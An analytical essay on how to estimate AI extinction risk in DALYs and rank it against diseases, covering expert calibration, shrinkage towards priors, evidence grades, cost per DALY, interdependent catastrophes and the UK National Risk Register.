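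These answers show how well calibrated an expert is, meaning how closely their confidence matches their record. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the truth about nine times out of ten. Such an expert would get four or fewer right out of ten only about once in 7,000 tests, so a score that low is strong evidence of poor calibration.

An expert can be well calibrated yet give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke's Classical Model, the method WHO used, therefore gives each expert one score for statistical accuracy and another for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and a more confident colleague scores 0.01 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.02. If both pass the cut-off,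 the first expert gets 96% of their combined weight.

In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report that only 4 of the 72 experts passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, compared with 29% of experts in other studies of this kind. They blame the project's constraints, since face-to-face interviews were ruled out and the interviewers were new to the method. Experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate.

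Combining the experts' estimates helped a great deal. Weighting everyone on a panel equally gave acceptable accuracy but very wide ranges, and the average informativeness score fell from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5. Performance weights raised it to 1.14 with only a small loss of accuracy. On the combined score, performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 panels. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because Aspinall and colleagues used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result. Many panels also shared members, so the 112 results are not independent.

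Knowing a subject does not make someone good at judging their own uncertainty about it. For AI, the average of many people's forecasts is therefore safer to rely on than the forecast of the most confident person.

WHO repeated the exercise for its latest estimates, with about 150 experts making more than 1,400 sets of assessments. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026), in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, put the burden of contaminated food in 2021 at 57.1 million DALYs (interval 39.4 to 81.1 million) and 1.52 million deaths. WHO's first estimate, for 2010, was 33 million DALYs and 420,000 deaths. Lake and colleagues find that the burden fell between 2000 and 2021, so the higher estimate must come from wider coverage and new methods. For example, they added arsenic and lead, which were among the most damaging hazards. An uncertainty interval covers only the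 hazards that researchers include, so the one for 2010 couldn't account for these additions.

This precedent supports putting expert judgement into an official burden estimate, but the experts had a much easier task than AI forecasters do because they were dividing up a total that came from other evidence. The 42 hazards caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021, and WHO attributed 866 million of them to food. Even if every case had come from food, the estimate would only have tripled. Forecasts of extinction from AI differ by a factor of thousands, and nothing observed so far puts a similar limit on the error.

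### Projecting deaths from climate change

WHO has also published estimates of deaths that have not happened yet. Hales, Kovats and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change*, projected deaths in the 2030s and 2050s for a subset of the possible health effects. They assumed that economies would keep growing and health would keep improving. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the result was about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050:

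| Cause | Additional deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Childhood undernutrition | 95,000 |
| Malaria | 60,000 |
| Diarrhoea | 48,000 |
| Heat, among elderly people | 38,000 |

An official health body can therefore publish a forecast before the predicted deaths occur. But all four causes already kill people every year, so researchers can study how deaths change with temperature, rainfall and harvests, whereas extinction from AI has no smaller version that happens every year for them to study.

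The climate figure is also conditional on continued growth and better health care, and it leaves out effects that the researchers did not model, so it isn't an average over everything that might happen. An AI forecast that assumes rapid progress has the same limitation.

### What can be scored before a catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, and waiting a few years provides little evidence about its accuracy. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5% a century. If humanity survives the next ten years, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50% to 49.9%, because survival was very likely under both.

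Survival is much stronger evidence against forecasts of high risk in the near future than against forecasts of low or distant risk. If we initially consider a 70% risk and a 1% risk over three years equally likely, surviving those years reduces the probability that the 70% forecast is correct from 50% to 23%.

Organisers can also ask forecasters about events that will happen soon, such as the length of software tasks that AI will be able to complete by the end of the year. These questions serve the same purpose as WHO's seed questions and show who understands how AI is developing. They are less useful for identifying who is good at judging very small probabilities. Even if 1% is the right probability for each of 300 unrelated events, there is a 5% chance that none of them happens. A dozen seed questions therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster whose 1% estimates are accurate from one whose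 1% estimates should be 0.1%.

Consistency is easier to check. A forecaster should not give a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, but the median answers to the 2023 survey did. A consistent forecast can still be wrong, but failing such a check is a good reason to give a forecast less weight.

### Evidence about single steps

Experiments can test some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

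An analyst can use this result to revise one input. Suppose they had given a 50% chance that these models would help novices substantially. Suppose also that a trial of this size would find no significant difference 30% of the time if the models did help, and 95% of the time if they didn't. The revised probability is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

The estimated risk from novices who use these models would then fall by about half. The trial gives no reason to lower the estimates for trained biologists or for the stronger models that companies have released since.

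In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

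METR's view that the risk is low is a judgement by well-informed outsiders, not a measurement. It depends on models having limited capabilities, so the risk may not stay low as they improve. An analyst could use this view to support a low figure for 2026, but not for the rest of the century.

### The case for leaving forecasts out

Epidemiologists have good reasons to keep unscored forecasts off a burden list. Readers trust the list because its entries follow the same rules. Extinction would cause 459 billion DALYs, so anyone who persuades a committee that a new danger has a 2% chance of killing everyone this century can place it above diabetes, and no data could prove them wrong.

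GBD itself sometimes omits an estimate instead of guessing. COVID-19 caused 212 million DALYs in 2021, but Brauer and colleagues did not attribute any of them to risk factors because they thought the data were too limited. They still counted the deaths, whereas leaving out an AI forecast removes the entire entry. A funder who works down the list will treat a missing entry as a forecast of zero burden.

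Some analysts would go further and avoid using a single probability. They describe a problem as deeply uncertain when informed people cannot agree on how the system works or how likely its outcomes are. They advise looking for decisions that make sense across all plausible probabilities. Suppose a $500 million programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk, whatever that risk is. It would be at least as cost-effective as the best global health charities, at about $100 per DALY, if the risk is 0.11% or more. A funder who is sure the risk is above that can support the programme without choosing between estimates of 0.4% and 10%. But this approach doesn't help someone whose plausible range includes 0.01%, and it still needs an estimate of what the programme would achieve.

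### Including them with a grade

Zheng and colleagues argue against ignoring weak evidence. Some one-star risks will probably turn out to be harmless, but it is unlikely that all will, so acting on the whole group should improve health on average. This argument applies only partly to catastrophes. Studies have measured harm in people for every one-star risk, but none have done so for extinction from AI, so giving an AI forecast one star would overstate the evidence for it.

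A separate scale would avoid this. An analyst could use four grades:

| Grade | Basis of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recorded deaths and illness | Heart disease |
| B | A model fitted to past events of the same kind | Influenza pandemics |
| C | Judgement by experts with scored answers to related questions | Share of salmonella cases caught from food |
| D | Judgement that nobody can yet score | Extinction caused by AI |

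Readers can easily overlook a grade when the number beside it is large. Brauer and colleagues address a similar problem by calculating their results both with and without the one-star and two-star pairings. Excluding these pairings lowers the share of the world's DALYs attributed to risk factors only from 41.4% to 37.5%, but some entries change much more. The burden attributed to high body mass index drops from 128.5 million DALYs to 62.0 million, and the burden attributed to second-hand smoke drops from 34.9 million to zero. A list that includes catastrophes could likewise appear in two versions, with and without the grade D entries.

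### Shrinking forecasts towards a sceptical prior

Publishing two versions leaves the funder to decide how much to believe the less certain one. An analyst can calculate this using shrinkage. They start with a prior, the probability they would have given before hearing the forecast, and move it further towards the forecast the more reliable the forecast is.

If a funder ranks 100 hazards by rough estimates of their expected burden, many of those at the top will be there because somebody overestimated them. The rougher the estimates, the more the funder needs to lower the highest ones.

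Suppose the prior for extinction from AI is 0.1% a century and a forecaster says 5%. Because the two differ so much, it is easier to work with powers of ten:

1. The prior is 10^−3 and the forecast is 10^−1.3.
2. The analyst thinks the prior could easily be wrong by a factor of about 3, or half a power of ten, and the forecast by a factor of 10, or one power of ten.
3. Each gets a weight of 1 divided by its error squared. That is 1/0.5² = 4 for the prior and 1/1² = 1 for the forecast, or 80% and 20%.
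4. The combined exponent is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−1.3) = −2.66, which is a probability of 0.22%.

This 0.22% is a median. Expected burden depends on the mean, which is higher because the probability could be far above 0.22% but at most 0.22 percentage points below it. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 0.37%. The expected burden is then 17 million DALYs a year, compared with 236 million if the analyst accepts the forecast.

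The next table shows how much the result depends on the forecaster's reliability, with the same prior and the same 5% forecast.

| Typical error of the forecast | Weight on the forecast | Mean probability | DALYs a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 20% | 0.37% | 17 |
| Factor of 3 | 50% | 0.98% | 45 |
| Factor of 2 | 73% | 2.1% | 98 |

AI's expected burden would be greater than that of diabetes if a forecaster's record justified the last row, but only a fifth as large if it justified the first. Scoring forecasters on nearer questions is therefore worthwhile, even though it can't show how reliable they are about extinction.

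The choice of prior matters even more. In the original example, raising the prior from 0.01% to 1% raises the estimate from 2.7 million to 109 million DALYs a year. The reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected have averages from about 0.03% to 4%, so they do not determine which prior is right. A sceptical prior is not necessarily better supported than the forecast it corrects.

Shrinkage can also count the same doubts twice. A forecaster who says 5% may have started from a low base rate and moved up after considering the arguments. Shrinking that forecast towards the same base rate would understate the risk the forecaster believes the evidence supports. Analysts should therefore ask forecasters how they reached their numbers, and shrink a forecast less if it already accounts for the base rate.

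A grade is better for a published list, because readers can see the original forecast and apply their own prior. A funder dividing a budget needs a number, and should state the prior and the assumed error so that others can redo the calculation.

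## Placing AI risk on a burden-ranked list

A funder needs a single burden estimate to place AI on a ranked list of diseases, and every choice described so far changes that estimate. Each row of the table below changes one choice from the baseline, which is a 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. The rank is where AI would fall among the causes in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*.

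| Change from the baseline | DALYs a year (millions) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 1st |
| Probability of 0.4% by 2100 | 25 | 27th–39th |
| Probability of 3% by 2100 | 189 | 2nd |
| Probability of 10% by 2100 | 653 | 1st |
| Half of humanity dies | 118 | 4th |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 24 | 27th–39th |
| All the risk falls in 2030–2044: entry for 2026 | 0 | Last |
| All the risk falls in 2030–2044: entry for a year in that period | 1,570 | 1st |
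| Life-years discounted at 3%, for diseases too | 109 | About 3rd |
| Everyone over the next 100 years counts | 513 | 1st |
| 10 billion people for a million years count | 5,100,000 | 1st |
| Forecast shrunk towards a prior of 0.1% | 17 | About 40th |

(Some ranks are ranges because the paper's chart covers the 26 largest causes and only a few smaller ones.)

Counting a million years of future lives raises the result by 4.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), far more than any other choice. The low and high probabilities differ by 1.4 orders, shrinkage changes the result by 1.1, and the share of people who die changes it by 1.0. Discounting life-years changes it by only 0.3. The effect of timing is harder to score because an average year in the dangerous period is 0.8 orders above the baseline, but the entry for 2026 is zero.

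Discounting lowers AI's rank less than its total burden, because the burden of diseases shrinks too. At a 3% discount rate, heart disease still ranks above AI, and so does stroke, with about 120 million DALYs if each person who dies of it loses 20 years. Neonatal disorders fall the most, from 170 million DALYs to about 75 million, because each newborn who dies loses nearly 90 years, most of them far in the future.

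Ranks can also hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. AI stays in first place whether the chance of extinction this century is 5% or 50%. But thirteen causes have burdens between 42 and 57 million DALYs, so lowering the chance from 1.25% to 0.9% would move AI from 10th place to 23rd. A list should therefore show the DALYs beside each rank.

### Combining the choices

An analyst can't simply combine the lowest probability with the lowest death toll, because smaller disasters are more likely. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, an online post about the 2022 forecasting tournament, shows how much the toll matters. It converts the superforecasters' probabilities for 2100 into expected deaths:

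| Expected deaths by 2100 (millions) | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies, counted as exactly 10% | 22.0 | 41.4 |
| Extinction | 39.3 | 7.7 |

Nuclear war ranks first among disasters that kill more than 10% of people, and AI ranks first for extinction. These categories overlap, since extinction also kills more than 10% of people. If each death is counted once and disasters with survivors kill 10% of people, the expected toll is about 57 million deaths for AI and 48 million for nuclear war. If those disasters killed 20% instead, nuclear war would lead by about 89 million to 75 million.

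A risk can also have a high probability of catastrophe but a small expected burden. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found more than a 10% chance of catastrophe for most AI risks, but it counted a million deaths as a catastrophe. A 10% chance of exactly a million deaths within five years is equivalent to about 1.2 million DALYs a year, less than the 6.2 million caused by typhoid and paratyphoid, which rank 81st.

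An analyst who wants a cautious total could start with the superforecasters' probability of 0.4% by 2100 and shrink it towards the 0.1% prior, again giving the forecast a weight of 20%. The mean probability is then 0.24% a century, and the expected burden is 11 million DALYs a year, which would rank between 56th and 81st. Discounting life-years at 3% lowers the burden to 5 million DALYs a year.

For a generous estimate, suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, all of it between 2030 and 2044. The expected burden in each of those years is 3.2 billion DALYs, more than the world's annual disease burden. Including a million years of future lives raises the expected burden to 70 trillion DALYs per year.

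The generous total is about 14 million times the cautious one, or about 600 times if future lives are excluded. Neither is a good central estimate, because the cautious one may count the same doubts twice and the generous one relies on a high forecast and a short period of danger.

Some published inputs are higher still. Gan uses a 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project and cites another researcher who gives the same figure for a period of rapid progress with almost no safety effort. If the full 75% were extinction risk spread over a century, the expected burden would be 6.3 billion DALYs a year. But a forecast that assumes almost no safety effort covers only one scenario, as Marcus Williams's 70% does, so it cannot be used in a ranked list without adjustment.

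### Mean, median and the chance of exceeding heart disease

Analysts who agree on all the forecasts can still rank the risks differently. Suppose five equally credible forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Suppose also that the three published estimates for natural pandemics, 32, 68 and 109 million DALYs a year, are equally credible. The next table compares both risks with stroke.

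| | Mean DALYs a year (millions) | Median (millions) | Chance of exceeding heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 107 | 5 | 20% |
| Natural pandemics | 70 | 68 | 0% |
| Stroke | 157 | 157 | About 0.1% |

By the mean, the order is stroke, AI, pandemics. By the median, it is stroke, pandemics, AI. By the chance of exceeding heart disease, AI comes first. One forecaster in five gives AI a burden above 193 million, whereas stroke would exceed heart disease only if GBD's estimates for both were badly wrong. (The 0.1% treats the errors in the two estimates as independent and normally distributed.)

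The mean is still the right measure of expected burden. If the forecaster with the highest estimate raised it from 10% to 90%, the expected burden would rise, but the median and the chance that AI risk's burden exceeds that of heart disease would not change.

The chance that AI's burden exceeds that of heart disease is still worth publishing beside the mean of 107 million, because a funder could not tell from the mean alone that four of the five forecasters would rank heart disease above AI.

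### From a ranking to a grant

A funder could not choose between grants using a burden ranking alone, even a perfect one. Suppose $500 million of heart disease research would cut that disease's burden by 0.2% for ten years. The table compares this research with two possible AI programmes at the same price. All the effects are illustrative.

| | Burden (million DALYs a year) | Effect of $500 million | DALYs averted (millions) | Cost per DALY |
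|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 193 | 0.2% of the burden for ten years | 3.9 | $130 |
| AI, 5% risk over a century | 236 | 0.01% of the risk | 2.3 | $218 |
| AI, 0.4% risk by 2100 | 25 | 1% of the risk | 18.4 | $27 |

If the AI risk is 5%, AI has a larger burden than heart disease, but heart disease research averts a DALY at a lower cost. If the risk is 0.4% and AI research is more effective than in the first case, AI has about an eighth of the burden of heart disease, but AI research averts a DALY for a fifth of the cost. To match the heart disease programme, AI research must reduce a 5% risk by about one part in 6,000, or a 0.4% risk by about one part in 480.

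Existing spending can suggest where the next dollar might go further. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, which is about 21 cents per expected DALY of the baseline burden. NIH spent about $41 per North American DALY on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, one of the conditions it funded least relative to burden. The figures come from different years and cover different places, but the gap is very large. If little money has gone into a field, some of its best projects may still lack funding, or it may be that nobody knows how to spend more money well.

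*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* similarly compares AI risk with nuclear risk. Using the superforecasters' probabilities, it values a 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at up to $8.4 billion to the US government, and the same reduction in nuclear risk at $21 billion. But the United States spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, at least 100 times Ord's estimate of world spending on AI risk in 2020. On these forecasts, nuclear war therefore has the larger burden, but there may be more cheap ways left to reduce AI risk. According to the post, nobody knows how much risk the existing spending removes.

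A commenter on the post said they had never seen a calculation like this used to justify a grant to reduce existential risk. Funders could help by publishing their calculations, including how much they expected each grant to reduce the risk.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Ranking by cost per DALY assumes that the value of one project doesn't depend on which others go ahead. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this assumption fails when projects are large enough to change how much people can consume.

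Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Martin and Pindyck measure benefits by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would give up. With risk aversion of 2, the results are:

- People would pay 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one.
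- They would pay 40% to prevent it if the other were still coming, because the other would leave them poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption matter more.
- They would pay 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because giving up the first 40% makes any further sacrifice hurt more.

Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since people would pay 40% for it and it costs 35%. But once they have agreed to pay 40% for one, they would give up only (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 33% of what remains for the other. That is less than the 35% it costs, so society should prevent only one of the two catastrophes.

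The general rule is that "benefits add, costs multiply". Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in welfare, B and K, and choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of all the (1 + K)s)

In another of their examples, averting catastrophe A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Catastrophes B and C are smaller, and averting each has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

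| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A funder who started with the best single project and then added to it would choose A, add B and stop at 1.39. The best choice leaves out A. Ranking the projects by benefit divided by cost would find that choice here, because the ratio is 2.4 for B and C but 2 for A. But this method can fail too. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the best choice is to prevent only the catastrophe with the lower ratio. In general, the funder has to compare every possible combination.

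Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, using numbers they stress are rough. With risk aversion of 2, society should prevent five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. The benefit of preventing a climate catastrophe is about 1.2 times the cost, which would be enough if climate were the only threat. But after society has paid to prevent the other five, the benefit has to be at least 1.45 times the cost. With risk aversion of 4, the climate catastrophe is worth preventing, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes are not.

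The seven threats do not include AI, and the model must be changed before it can cover extinction. In the model, people survive repeated catastrophes but are left poorer, so the presence of other threats makes preventing any one of them more valuable. When future lives count, background extinction risk makes prevention less valuable, because people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another.

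The risks remain interdependent even when a catastrophe only causes deaths. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They find that people would give up more than 10% of consumption to prevent major pandemics, and that they would give up much less if there were no separate danger of an economic collapse.

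The problem is negligible for most research grants. A $500 million programme costs less than 0.002% of US GDP, so it barely affects what people can afford. A government considering spending 8% of GDP on AI safety, as in Jones's simulations, would have to decide on that budget together with its plans for pandemics and climate change. Small programmes can also add up, so a government that approves them separately should check the total.

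### How the UK lists rare events

Governments already compare rare disasters with more common ones, usually without calculating an expected burden. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. The government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and place them on a grid.

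| Likelihood score | Probability within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2%–1% |
| 3 | 1%–5% |
| 4 | 5%–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. They score impact across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security, and the worst effects determine the overall impact score. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A national power outage also scores 5 for impact, but is much less likely.

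The grid suits emergency planners, who need to know which events to prepare for. It is little help in comparing expected burdens, because the highest impact score has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 1% of the population and one that killed everyone could both score 5. Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so the method might exclude extinction before anyone scored it.

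The lowest likelihood score covers just as wide a range. It includes any probability below 0.2% over five years, or 3.9% over a century, so an extinction risk with almost the burden of heart disease would get the same score as one a thousand times smaller. The baseline risk of 5% a century has a 0.26% chance of happening within five years and scores 2. If officials classed it as a deliberate attack, they would assess it over two years instead, and the chance would be 0.10%, which scores 1.

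AI has no position of its own on this grid because the UK government reserves the grid for sudden events and classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change. Officials must also consider how AI affects those sudden events, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI in more detail, states that traditional assessments based on probability and impact are "less effective" for chronic risks. Its AI entry describes possible harms, including the design of biological weapons, but gives no score for likelihood or impact.

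This classification fits gradual harms such as job losses, but it fits a sudden loss of control badly, since that would be an emergency. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already included them. A separate register may help specialists, but it does not put AI and pandemics on a common scale.

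The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also describes a reasonable worst case for each hazard in its first assessment of health security risks, which covers everything from sexually transmitted and gastrointestinal infections to possible pandemics. It puts respiratory infections with pandemic potential first. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) ranking could look very different, because a disease that kills steadily every year can have a large burden without ever causing an emergency.

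### A reviewer's checklist

Before comparing an expected-burden entry with a disease, a reviewer should check that the entry includes each of the following. The example uses the AI experts' median forecast from the 2022 tournament.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction caused by AI; disempowerment without deaths excluded |
| Overlap with other entries | May include AI-assisted pandemics and wars, so do not add it to those rows |
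| Probability and period | 3% by 2100 |
| Source and averaging method | AI experts in the 2022 tournament; median |
| Annual hazard and its timing | 0.041%, spread evenly over 74 years |
| Death toll | Everyone, 8.30 billion people; for disasters with survivors, give the mean toll |
| Years lost per death | 55.3, from the GBD 2019 reference life table |
| Discounting | None, as in current GBD figures |
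| Future people | Excluded; any estimate goes in a separate column |
| Adjustment of the forecast | None; if shrunk, give the prior and the assumed errors |
| Result and range | 189 million DALYs a year; 25 to 653 million for probabilities of 0.4% to 10% by 2100 |
| Evidence grade | D, a judgement that nobody can yet score |
| Effect of the proposed research | Needed only for a grant: the fall in probability, its cost and the reasons to expect it |

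A reviewer should reject an entry that omits the outcome, the period or the death toll, because nobody can check its arithmetic or correct it. If the entry omits the discounting or the treatment of future people, the reviewer may be able to work them out from the total. For example, a loss of 459 billion DALYs from extinction means the analyst counted only people alive now and did not discount their remaining years.
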